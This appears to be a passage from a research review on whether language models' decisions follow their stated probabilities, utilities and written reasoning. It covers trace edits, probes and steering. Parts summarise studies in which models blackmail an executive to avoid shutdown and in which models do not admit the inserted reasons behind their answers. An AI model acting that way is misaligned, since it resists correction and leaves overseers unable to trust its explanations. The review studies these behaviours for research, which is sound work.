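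The researchers attribute much of the original failure to the service's unstated priorities. But a change in priorities alone would normally catch more emergencies and also raise more false alarms. An improvement without more false alarms suggests that the default decisions had also made poor use of the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed, even at the same rate of false alarms. They couldn't test the service itself because that version was no longer available.

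Across the models, the fitted default ratios implied moderate to strong concern about missed emergencies, which seems hard to reconcile with a service that missed half of them. Poor calibration could explain the mismatch, and most of the models were poorly calibrated on these cases. Suppose a model reports a 10% chance of needing emergency care for patients who turn out to need it half the time, and refers only patients above that level. Its fitted ratio would imply that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but in practice it would refer only patients whose true risk was above 50%.

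The model had to estimate the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed to be admitted to the emergency room, and this wording could make the ratios even harder to interpret. A doctor may think that someone with a 10% chance of a heart attack definitely needs emergency care, because missing one would be so harmful. If the model interprets the question this way, its probability already reflects the harm of a missed case.

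### Supplying a probability

If a model's utilities stay the same, giving it a better probability should improve its decisions by a predictable amount. Yamin and colleagues tested this in the diagnosis study by adding each patient's reference probability to the prompt. They had calculated these probabilities from patient data or from an expert's statistical model. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones.

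The prediction failed because the supplied probability also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. When the researchers used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

The implied costs changed even when the researchers supplied the probability that the model itself had reported in another conversation. That number contained no outside information about the patient. The table shows the percentage of decisions that fitted costs explained under each prompt:

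| Model | No number supplied | Model's own probability | Reference probability | Cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |

The models' decisions were much easier to explain when the models were shown a probability. One reason may be that the model and the researchers were then using the same number. Without it, a model might estimate the risk differently in each conversation. The models could evidently apply a consistent rule to a probability they were given, but that rule differed from the one they had used before.

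This matters to anyone who adds a number to a prompt and expects only that input to change. Suppose a model behaves as if the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a miss and 0.1 for deferring. It then defers whenever the probability of disease is between about 3% and 90%. A hospital replaces the model's estimate of 30% for one patient with a better one of 60%, and expects the model to defer as before. But seeing the number might also make the model less willing to defer, so that it behaves as if the loss for deferring is 0.5. Diagnosing the disease would then have the lowest expected loss.

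How the model weighs deferral may not have changed. Since the prompt asked whether it could make a decision, a probability might just have made "Yes" a more natural answer. Either way, costs fitted before the change no longer predict what the model will do, so the hospital would have to collect decisions with the new prompt and fit the costs again.

### Prices, principles and particular choices

The same kind of mismatch occurs when models price gambles. A model might choose an 80% chance of $50 over a 10% chance of $450, but name a higher price for the riskier gamble. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that models did this in 38.9% of cases at their lowest reasoning settings and 25.4% at their highest. They did the opposite, choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher, in only 9.5% and 5.3% of cases, respectively. This asymmetry suggests that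 asking for a price systematically favors the riskier gamble.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular situations. They wrote 23 questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and made ten paraphrases of each. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, such as a self-driving car that could swerve and hit one person to avoid hitting five. For each question, they measured how far the share of answers that favored a principle differed between the general and specific prompts:

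$$D=\bigl|P(\text{principle}\mid\text{context})-P(\text{principle})\bigr|$$

The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 always endorsed one principle and always chose according to the other, which gave a difference of 1, the largest possible.

These averages probably overstate how inconsistent the models are, because the measure ignores the direction of differences, so those due to chance can't cancel out. For example, if a model favors a principle 70% of the time in both settings and there are only three scenarios, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.21.

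Some of the paired questions also ask about different things. One general question asked whether people put looks before financial success when choosing a partner. The scenarios instead asked the model to play a person with a certain income and appearance and say which of two partners it liked. So a model could correctly describe what most people do and still choose differently itself.

Other scenarios changed the stakes, for instance by having the car hit two people instead of one. A model with stable utilities might sacrifice one person to save five but refuse to sacrifice two, and Gu and colleagues would count that as a deviation from its principle. The study is good evidence that a model's general principle poorly predicts its particular choices, but weaker evidence that the model contradicts itself.

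### From preferences to effort

A model's preferences might also affect how well it performs. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 entities by comparing them in pairs. The models also ranked half of the entities directly, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested in separate conversations whether these preferences affected the models' advice, refusals and performance.

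When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated strongly with the models' own preferences (0.94 to 0.98). The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The result for recommendations is partly expected, because asking which entity deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers. Still, a user who asks for advice may get the model's own preferences without knowing it.

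The models' preferences between entities barely affected their performance. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, and one showed signs of the opposite. The largest effect the study describes was a change in accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they compared only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

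*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a similar result for writing. Blind judges preferred the work that would lead to the model's higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of pairs, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, they preferred the resulting work in 76.8% of pairs.

Clearly harmful consequences did have an effect, as work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence. The main test compared outcomes of the same type, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The differences in utility between these outcomes may have been too small to affect the writing, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from much larger differences.

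*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation did depend on who would receive the money. This needn't conflict with the results of Slama and colleagues, who measured success, because a model could keep trying for longer without solving more tasks. Preferences that predict a model's advice are thus an unreliable guide to its effort, much as the utilities in *Utility Engineering* failed to predict more than a third of answers to open questions.

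### Falling short of a known utility

In all these studies, researchers have to work out what the model values. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, avoided this by choosing the utility function themselves. They define rational value risk as the gap between the expected utility of the best possible reasoning and that of the model's actual reasoning:

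$$R=E[U_{\text{best}}]-E[U_{\text{model}}]$$

For mathematics and programming, Qian and He assigned a utility of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. They assumed that the best reasoning always succeeds, so the risk is the model's error rate. This rate was 0.04 for Qwen2.5 72B on school mathematics and 0.89 on competition problems. Qian and He interpret the difference as less rational reasoning on harder tasks, but a model that can't solve a problem isn't necessarily irrational, because it may assign the correct answer a higher utility and lack the skill to find it.

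Their conversation tests come closer to testing a model's own values. In one, each model judged its own answers and those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against the same reference answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger model's answers an average utility of 0.81 and its own 0.69. For Qwen2.5 72B, both averages were 0.97. Llama could apparently recognize answers better than those it usually wrote, though this gap too may reflect limited skill.

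Majority voting provides the best evidence that models don't use all of their ability. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama's risk fell from 0.45 with two votes to 0.21 with 32. Voting adds no knowledge and doesn't change what counts as a good answer, so more than half of the original loss came from how the model arrived at a single answer, rather than from a wrong objective or an inability to find the right answer.

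## What happens to the choice when the written reasoning is edited

A model has to decide whether a company should release a software update today or test it for another week. In its reasoning trace, it puts the chance of a serious fault at 50%, writes "cost of delay: 8, cost of error: 3" and recommends the release. The numbers support releasing, which has an expected cost of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 8 for waiting.

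An experimenter can test whether the numbers affected the choice by swapping them and letting the model continue from the edited text. If, after the swap, releasing now has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 = 4 and waiting costs 3, a model that uses the numbers should recommend more testing. If it does, the text has a causal role. If it still recommends the release, something other than the numbers produced the choice, perhaps the description of the company in the prompt, which the experimenter didn't change. Statisticians call it mediation when the description affects the choice through the numbers.

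If a model's choice stays the same after its written utility estimates are edited, the result is informative only if the edit changed which option the estimates favor. If the choice changes, the estimates affect it once they are in the text, but the model may still have written the original ones to fit a choice it already favored.

### How an edit can mislead

A model might detect that someone has changed its reasoning and behave differently as a result. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open reasoning models could detect such changes by altering half of their traces on exam questions. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at flagging the altered traces. A warning helped only slightly, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace.

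When the researchers told the models that one step had changed, the models could often find an irrelevant sentence (42.5 to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions), but they almost never found a paraphrased or missing step. A swapped pair of costs looks more like a paraphrase than an irrelevant sentence, so these models would probably miss it.

A model can undo an edit without saying so. In *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models probability questions along with draft solutions that contained a wrong count and a wrong answer. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, corrected 5 of 48 answers with a limit of 64 tokens (about 50 words) of review, and 24 with a limit of 320. With the longer limit, the larger Gemma 4 31B solved all 72 questions it was given. Whether a model undoes an edit thus depends on how much it writes afterwards and how capable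 it is.

Those questions contained the correct counts, so a model could recover them by rereading. But if the prompt never says what a delay would cost and the model makes up a number, it has nothing to check the edited number against.

The same distinction matters for a case in *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), in which an agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause global warming. Its final answer barely changed. The audit covered only 30 traces, and most users would want a model to return to a well-established fact.

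An edit may also fail to change the choice because it doesn't read like the model's own writing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, or threaten to expose private information. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often the models did either.

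The researchers then had each model continue many times from the same point and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior entirely. Part of the difference could come from other content in the sentences, since a model's own expression of doubt may already include a new plan.

Resampling a number this way works almost like a randomized trial. An experimenter could have the model write its cost estimates 100 times from the same point, then compare the recommendations that follow a high estimate for the cost of delay with those that follow a low one. The text before the estimates is identical each time, so chance decides which number appears. The model's estimates must vary for this to work, and the rest of the sentence containing the number should stay the same across samples.

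A model may write a deleted idea again two lines later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival outweighs other ethical considerations, took only about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and mattered more. This difference appeared only with repeated resampling. After a single deletion, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

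In this scenario, the model's stated motive had little effect on its choice. But the prompt still contained the threat of shutdown, so self-preservation could have influenced the model without appearing in its written reasoning. The researchers don't treat the result as proof that self-preservation had no influence.

Finally, any edit can change a close decision. A placebo edit measures this effect by rewording the text without changing its meaning, for instance by rewriting "cost of delay: 8" as "delay would cost 8". If 40 of 100 recommendations change after the swap and 10 of 100 change after the placebo, the numbers account for about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

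### Editing a filled-in rubric

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to swapping a model's utility estimates. Models filled in a structure, such as a grading checklist, before giving a decision. A fixed rule connects the structure to the decision, so every edit to the structure implies exactly one new answer.

In one task, the model marks eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. Qwen3 8B marked seven statements true and gave a 7. When the researchers changed one of those marks to false, it gave a 6. For another student, it marked four statements true but gave a 6. When the researchers replaced its checklist with the correct one, which had two statements marked true, it gave a 2.

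The other three tasks work in a similar way:

- In fact-checking, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- For statements about tables, it writes a query that determines whether the statement is true.
- For short computer programs, it lists the value of each variable at every step, which determines the output.

The four tasks had 1,233, 178, 1,252 and 788 cases. The twelve open models came from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families and had 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers introduced an error into the structure if the model had filled it in correctly, and substituted the correct structure if it had made a mistake. The model then had to give its decision immediately.

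The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decision matched the structure. The first three columns are averages over the twelve models, and the last two are for the largest one.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times | Qwen3 235B, before | Qwen3 235B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63 | 58 | 46 | 83 | 83 |
| Fact-checking claims | 70 | 55 | 46 | 45 | 12 |
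| Statements about tables | 29 | 48 | 22 | 66 | 77 |
| Output of programs | 46 | 30 | 23 | 74 | 17 |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the drop of about 18 to 24 points from the first column to the third on three of the tasks. That drop overstates how often models ignored the edits, because the third column requires two consistent decisions instead of one. A model that counts correctly 80% of the time, with or without an edit, would be right both times in 64% of cases if its mistakes were independent. Its score would fall by 16 points even though it never ignored an edit.

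Comparing the first two columns is fairer. Between them, consistency drops by an average of only 5 points for grading and rises for statements about tables. The drops of about 15 points for fact-checking and programs are harder to dismiss.

Models ignored edits most clearly when they could reach the answer without the written reasoning. In the program task, the program is still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out the output directly. After the edits, Qwen3 235B's answers matched the altered steps only 17% of the time, compared with 26% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. A chemistry grade is harder to reach another way because it is the number of checklist items marked true, and the largest model followed edited checklists as often as its own.

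A model that ignores an edit may still be reasoning correctly. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. The researchers changed the intermediate value in the trace from 4 to 7, which implies an output of 14. A model that still answers 8 gives the program's correct output, but it counts as failing to follow its trace.

Models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a model's choice by correcting its written reasoning. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers could make corrections only where the model had already gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

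When the model passed its structure to an outside program that computed the decision, the drop from the first column to the third shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the problem was arithmetic. But poor arithmetic would hurt decisions before the edit too, so it can't explain Qwen3 235B's fall from 74% to 17%. For the programs, they conclude that capable models bypassed the trace. An outside program prevents this because the model no longer computes the decision itself.

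Telling models to trust the edited structure helped much less reliably. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3 8B was consistent both times in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but in 21% of fact-checking cases, down from 31%. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading figure to 73% and left the fact-checking figure almost unchanged, at 29%.

A cost estimate could behave like either the checklist or the program steps. If the description of the company makes an immediate release look clearly right, the model may choose it without using its cost estimates. The estimates may matter much more in a close decision that depends on the arithmetic. The models in this study ran without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models could respond differently.

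### What happens when only correct answers count

Some researchers test edits only on questions the model originally got right, which can make models look more responsive to their reasoning than they are. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, uses mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved.

In a hypothetical test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, a model answers 80% of the easy questions correctly and responds properly to an edit on 70% of them. For the hard questions, the figures are 20% and 30%. The model responds properly on 50% of all 100 questions. But of the 50 it answers correctly, 40 are easy and 10 are hard, so it responds properly on 28 + 3 = 31 of them, or 62%.

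Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for this gap. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $A$ be 1 if the model responds properly to the edit. Then

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)$, is positive when the two successes tend to occur together. In the example it is 0.31 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, and dividing by 0.5 gives the gap of 12 percentage points.

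On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 responded properly to 50.7% of edits overall and 58.1% of edits on problems it had solved. This 7.4-point gap was clearly above zero. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, two of which could be due to chance. Differences in the number of calculation steps accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, which fits the idea that models are more likely both to solve easy problems and to respond properly to edits on them.

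Pan and Pan gave the model the edited calculation as a new problem instead of editing the model's own trace, so the 50.7% doesn't measure how much a trace matters. The warning about selection still applies. A decision about costs may have no correct answer, but experimenters could make a similar mistake by testing only cases where the choice already fitted the stated costs. Those are the cases in which the model was most likely to be using them.

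### Deleting a step or inserting a conclusion

Most reasoning traces have no checklist, so researchers delete or insert whole sentences. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one step at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. Removing a step changed fewer than 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers to medical questions, but 74 to 88% of o4-mini's answers on five of the six tasks.

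A reasoning step may be unnecessary because the other steps repeat its content. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, almost any single step was enough to produce the same answer. Deleting one step therefore shows little about what would happen if all of them were wrong.

Removing a single step from the written reasoning changed the answer more often when the evidence conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and criticizes the acting. With only one clue, removing a step changed 3% of Claude's answers, 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's. With conflicting clues, it changed 35%, 28% and 30%. A decision in which each option has drawbacks resembles the problems with conflicting clues, which is some reason to expect that the drawbacks written in the reasoning would affect the choice.

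In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a small maze. At each of 240 points, they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice of move was the correct one, then made the model choose immediately. They analyzed the 201 points where this second choice differed from the move the model had eventually made without the edit.

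The insertion was very effective unless the model had nearly settled on a move:

| Probability of the move it eventually made | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70 to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85 to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or above | 62.5% |

Inserting a neutral sentence as a placebo changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered.

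Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one position in the maze with the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move that fitted the reasoning and 13 to 17% to the move that fitted the prompt, so written reasoning can influence the choice more than the prompt does.

These results are stronger than those for the rubrics, but the edits were also more direct. The inserted sentence named a move, so the model could follow it without weighing drawbacks. The model also had no chance to reconsider before choosing. If it could have reasoned further, it might have returned to its original move, just as the Gemma models often recovered the right count.

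### Inserted reasons that the model doesn't report

A reason inserted into a model's written reasoning can change its answer without appearing in the model's explanation of that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included an expected item, such as Einstein. The researchers then began the models' reasoning with a decision to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. Some reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

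The table shows how often the models still included the expected item and how often they mentioned the inserted reason when asked about the omission.

| Model | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason | Reason admitted, plausible | Reason admitted, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

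Without the insertion, the models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted text had a large effect. Every insertion contained an instruction to leave the item out as well as a reason, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the reason. Qwen3 235B left the item out about equally often with both kinds of reason, which suggests that the instruction caused most of the effect.

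Hao and colleagues describe the missing explanations as concealment. Models might instead be unable to identify what caused their answers, which would fit their difficulty in detecting edits. But Qwen3 235B acknowledged plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, and inability alone doesn't explain that difference. Under either explanation, changing a cost is a much better test of whether it affected a model's choice than asking the model.

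### Reasons for rejecting a job applicant

Hiring is closer to the decisions in which people use utilities, because it has no single correct answer and the model must weigh several considerations. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They chose eight prompts for which the model's decisions varied from run to run.

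For each résumé and name, the researchers collected 500 traces and restarted the model from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and measured the effect of a group $G$ as the average change in the chance of an interview when one of its sentences appears:

$$\text{Effect}(G)=E\bigl[P(\text{yes}\mid \text{text up to sentence } i)-P(\text{yes}\mid \text{text up to sentence } i-1)\bigr]$$

If the chance of an interview is 50% before the model writes that an applicant is overqualified and 35% afterwards, that sentence has an effect of −15 percentage points. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified were among those that lowered the chance most. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too.

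The model wrote some kinds of sentence more often for Black women and others more often for White men. These differences correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview rates between the two groups.

The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence than the sentence effects because it doesn't come from resampling. A model that is already likely to reject an applicant may call them overqualified for that reason, and the regression would still count this as an effect of the sentence. The mediation was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

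### Changing the scenario instead of the trace

Researchers can also edit the point deductions in the prompt and let the model reason from the beginning. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system in areas such as health care. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting usually deducted between 0 and 60 points. The prompt also gave the chance that inspection would reveal a problem and described how serious such problems tended to be.

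Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection and changed one feature at a time. Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91 to 100% of cases, and making the potential problem more serious did so in 79 to 100%. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% had less effect, changing the decision in 9% of cases for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8.

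The payoffs suggest that probability should have mattered more. If every problem would cause a failed launch, finding one before launch saves 150 points, so inspecting is worthwhile when it costs less than $150p$ points, where $p$ is the probability of a problem. At a probability of 70%, the threshold is 105 points, above the highest inspection cost of 60. Skipping an inspection may still sometimes be reasonable, since a minor problem might not ruin a launch.

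When the models had explained their choice by comparing expected payoffs, their decisions changed as predicted in 59% of tests for o3, 73% for Sonnet, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Opus. These results give only limited support to the explanations because the category was so broad. The coding rules included any explanation that compared payoffs, and 92 to 100% of all explanations at this stage qualified. Every prompt supplied payoffs to compare, so the category can't distinguish explanations that reflect the decision from those that only use the right vocabulary.

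Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases in which each edit could plausibly matter, so the percentages don't show how often costs or probabilities determine the decision in general.

After an edit to the prompt, the model may write new costs and use them to choose, or it may respond directly to the new facts and write matching costs afterwards. Both can happen at once, so a changed choice does not show whether the model used the costs it wrote. The diagnosis and triage experiments in which researchers supplied costs in the prompt have the same limitation. An edit to the written reasoning leaves the facts unchanged and tests only how the text affects the choice.

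To separate the paths, let $Y(x,m)$ be the chance of a particular choice with prompt $x$ and reasoning $m$. If a new prompt $x'$ leads the model to write new reasoning $m'$, then

$$\text{total effect}=Y(x',m')-Y(x,m),\qquad \text{effect through the text}=Y(x,m')-Y(x,m)$$

In the software example, the model might recommend releasing the update 90% of the time when the prompt says that a delay will lose an important customer. When the prompt leaves out that customer, the model might write new reasoning and recommend the release 20% of the time. If the experimenter puts the new reasoning under the original prompt, the model might recommend the release 60% of the time. Changing the reasoning alone would then account for 30 points of the 70-point drop.

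In a similar experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They selected reasoning traces that never mentioned the hint and moved parts of them into a prompt without it. The more of a trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. If a model's view of a delay also affects many parts of its reasoning, changing only the line with the cost could leave most of that view's influence in place.

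### Editing a utility number

There appears to be no published study in which researchers edit a utility number that a model has written in an open-ended decision and then let the model finish. The closest experiments make it likely that swapping the two costs would change some recommendations, at least in open models, but they don't show how many.

Edited estimates might influence the choice either more or less than edits did in the rubric study. They might have more influence because the prompt usually doesn't state the true cost of a delay, so a model has less reason to reject an edited figure than an incorrect step in a program. They might have less because an open-ended decision has no fixed rule, so the model could keep its original recommendation by adding another consideration, such as damage to the company's reputation.

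A direct test would let the model continue reasoning after the edit and use changes large enough to cross the threshold. It would compare these changes with placebo edits and resampled numbers, and include cases where the original choice didn't fit the stated costs. For now, researchers could run it only on models that let them supply part of the reasoning trace, and Napa and colleagues note that the leading proprietary models don't allow this.

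## What the model's internal activations show about its decisions

Editing a reasoning trace changes only what the model has written. With an open model, researchers can also examine the internal activations that produce the text and change them directly.

### Probes and steering

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to read something from this list, such as whether the model will order a scan. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

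$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Researchers fit the weights on some cases and test them on others. They often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case where the model orders a scan than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might read a patient's age from the activations of a model that ignores age when deciding on scans. Steering tests whether information affects behavior. Researchers average the activations over two groups of cases, such as high and low confidence, and add some multiple of the difference while the model runs:

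$$h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad v=\bar h_{\text{high}}-\bar h_{\text{low}}$$

If the model's choices change, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction doesn't change them, the direction $v$ affects the choice.

Probes and interventions can give different results. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. At the first step, before any error appeared in the text, its AUROC was 0.79. Four attempts to use this signal to correct the errors failed. One attempt, which copied activations from correct traces into wrong ones, made the output incoherent. That failure is only weak evidence that the model does not use the signal, because a gentler edit might have worked.

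### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a four-phase experiment to test whether a model's internal confidence determines when it declines to answer.

In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

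In the second phase, GPT-4o could decline to answer. It declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. For each extra 10 percentage points of confidence it had in the first phase, its chance of declining was about 12 points lower. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor the researchers tested, although most of the variation in the choices remained unexplained.

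GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. If a correct answer is worth 1 and declining is worth 0, this threshold implies that a wrong answer is worth about −3.3. But the prompt included the advice "better to be safe than sorry", so this value may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, towards high or low confidence. The model declined 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. It was right on about 51% of the extra questions it answered under high-confidence steering, compared with 59% of the questions it answered under low-confidence steering. The confidence signal therefore had a large effect on whether the model answered, but was a weak guide to which answers were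 right.

The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. This split is less informative than it looks because their measure of confidence included the probability of declining. A model that picks its most probable option will decline whenever declining is most probable, so a change in this measure is almost the same as a change in the choice. They also built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly favored its answer over declining with cases where it barely did, so the direction may combine confidence with a tendency to decline.

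In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a threshold $T$, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o responded to both its confidence and the threshold, but it was far too cautious. If $C$ is its confidence from the first phase, it was equally likely to answer or decline when

$$T=1.80\,C-97.6$$

When one model was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. Other models weighted their confidence differently, with multipliers from 0.66 to 1.49. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

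### The internal signal and the reported number

The models reported their confidence in a separate prompt, so these reports couldn't have caused the decisions, but they still helped predict them. In all four models, reported confidence and confidence based on probabilities each improved on predictions made from the other alone. The correlation between the two was only 0.3 to 0.4.

Both measures seem to come from a richer internal state. A probe on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in reported confidence and 58% in the other measure. Given the activations, neither measure helped much in predicting the other.

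*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma produces the confidence rating it reports. Gemma stored an estimate at the line break after its answer, before it was asked for a rating, and retrieved it when asked. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a question with low confidence to one with high confidence, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Probes could also read confidence at the next token, but steering there had no effect. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in reported confidence, so the model seems to evaluate its answer separately from producing it.

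This helps explain how a model's decisions can reflect an internal estimate that its reported number only partly captures. For example, a model might order a scan for a patient because of its internal estimate, yet report a risk of 8%, just below the threshold for scanning. Studies that infer a latent belief from many of a model's answers, using outputs alone, reach a similar conclusion. But the experiments with activations measured models' confidence in their own answers to factual questions, mostly without reasoning, so the findings may not apply to estimates of a patient's risk of heart disease.

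*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to long reasoning traces. The three models studied usually proposed only one answer per trace but repeated it several times, often following it with "Wait" or "But". After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a direction in the model's activations that separated high ratings from low ones.

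Steering towards high confidence made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to begin a reconsideration, and steering towards low confidence made it 36 to 42 points more likely to. Steering along a direction fitted to the decision to stop reasoning had a similar effect on reconsideration but barely changed the confidence ratings. This suggests that confidence influences the decision to stop, and that the direction for stopping contains little of what determines the rating.

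Without steering, the internal signal also predicted stopping better than the reported rating did in two of the three models. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.64 for the signal, against 0.33 and 0.26 for the rating. When the final answer was wrong, the rating's correlations were close to zero, but the signal's were 0.36 and 0.58. In the third model, the signal didn't predict stopping at all.

Adding a confident sentence after a proposal made the models finish soon afterwards more often than steering did, but adding a doubtful sentence was less reliable than steering towards low confidence. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering shows what effect a direction can have, and that models may rely less on the direction when nobody intervenes.

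### Choices that form before the reasoning

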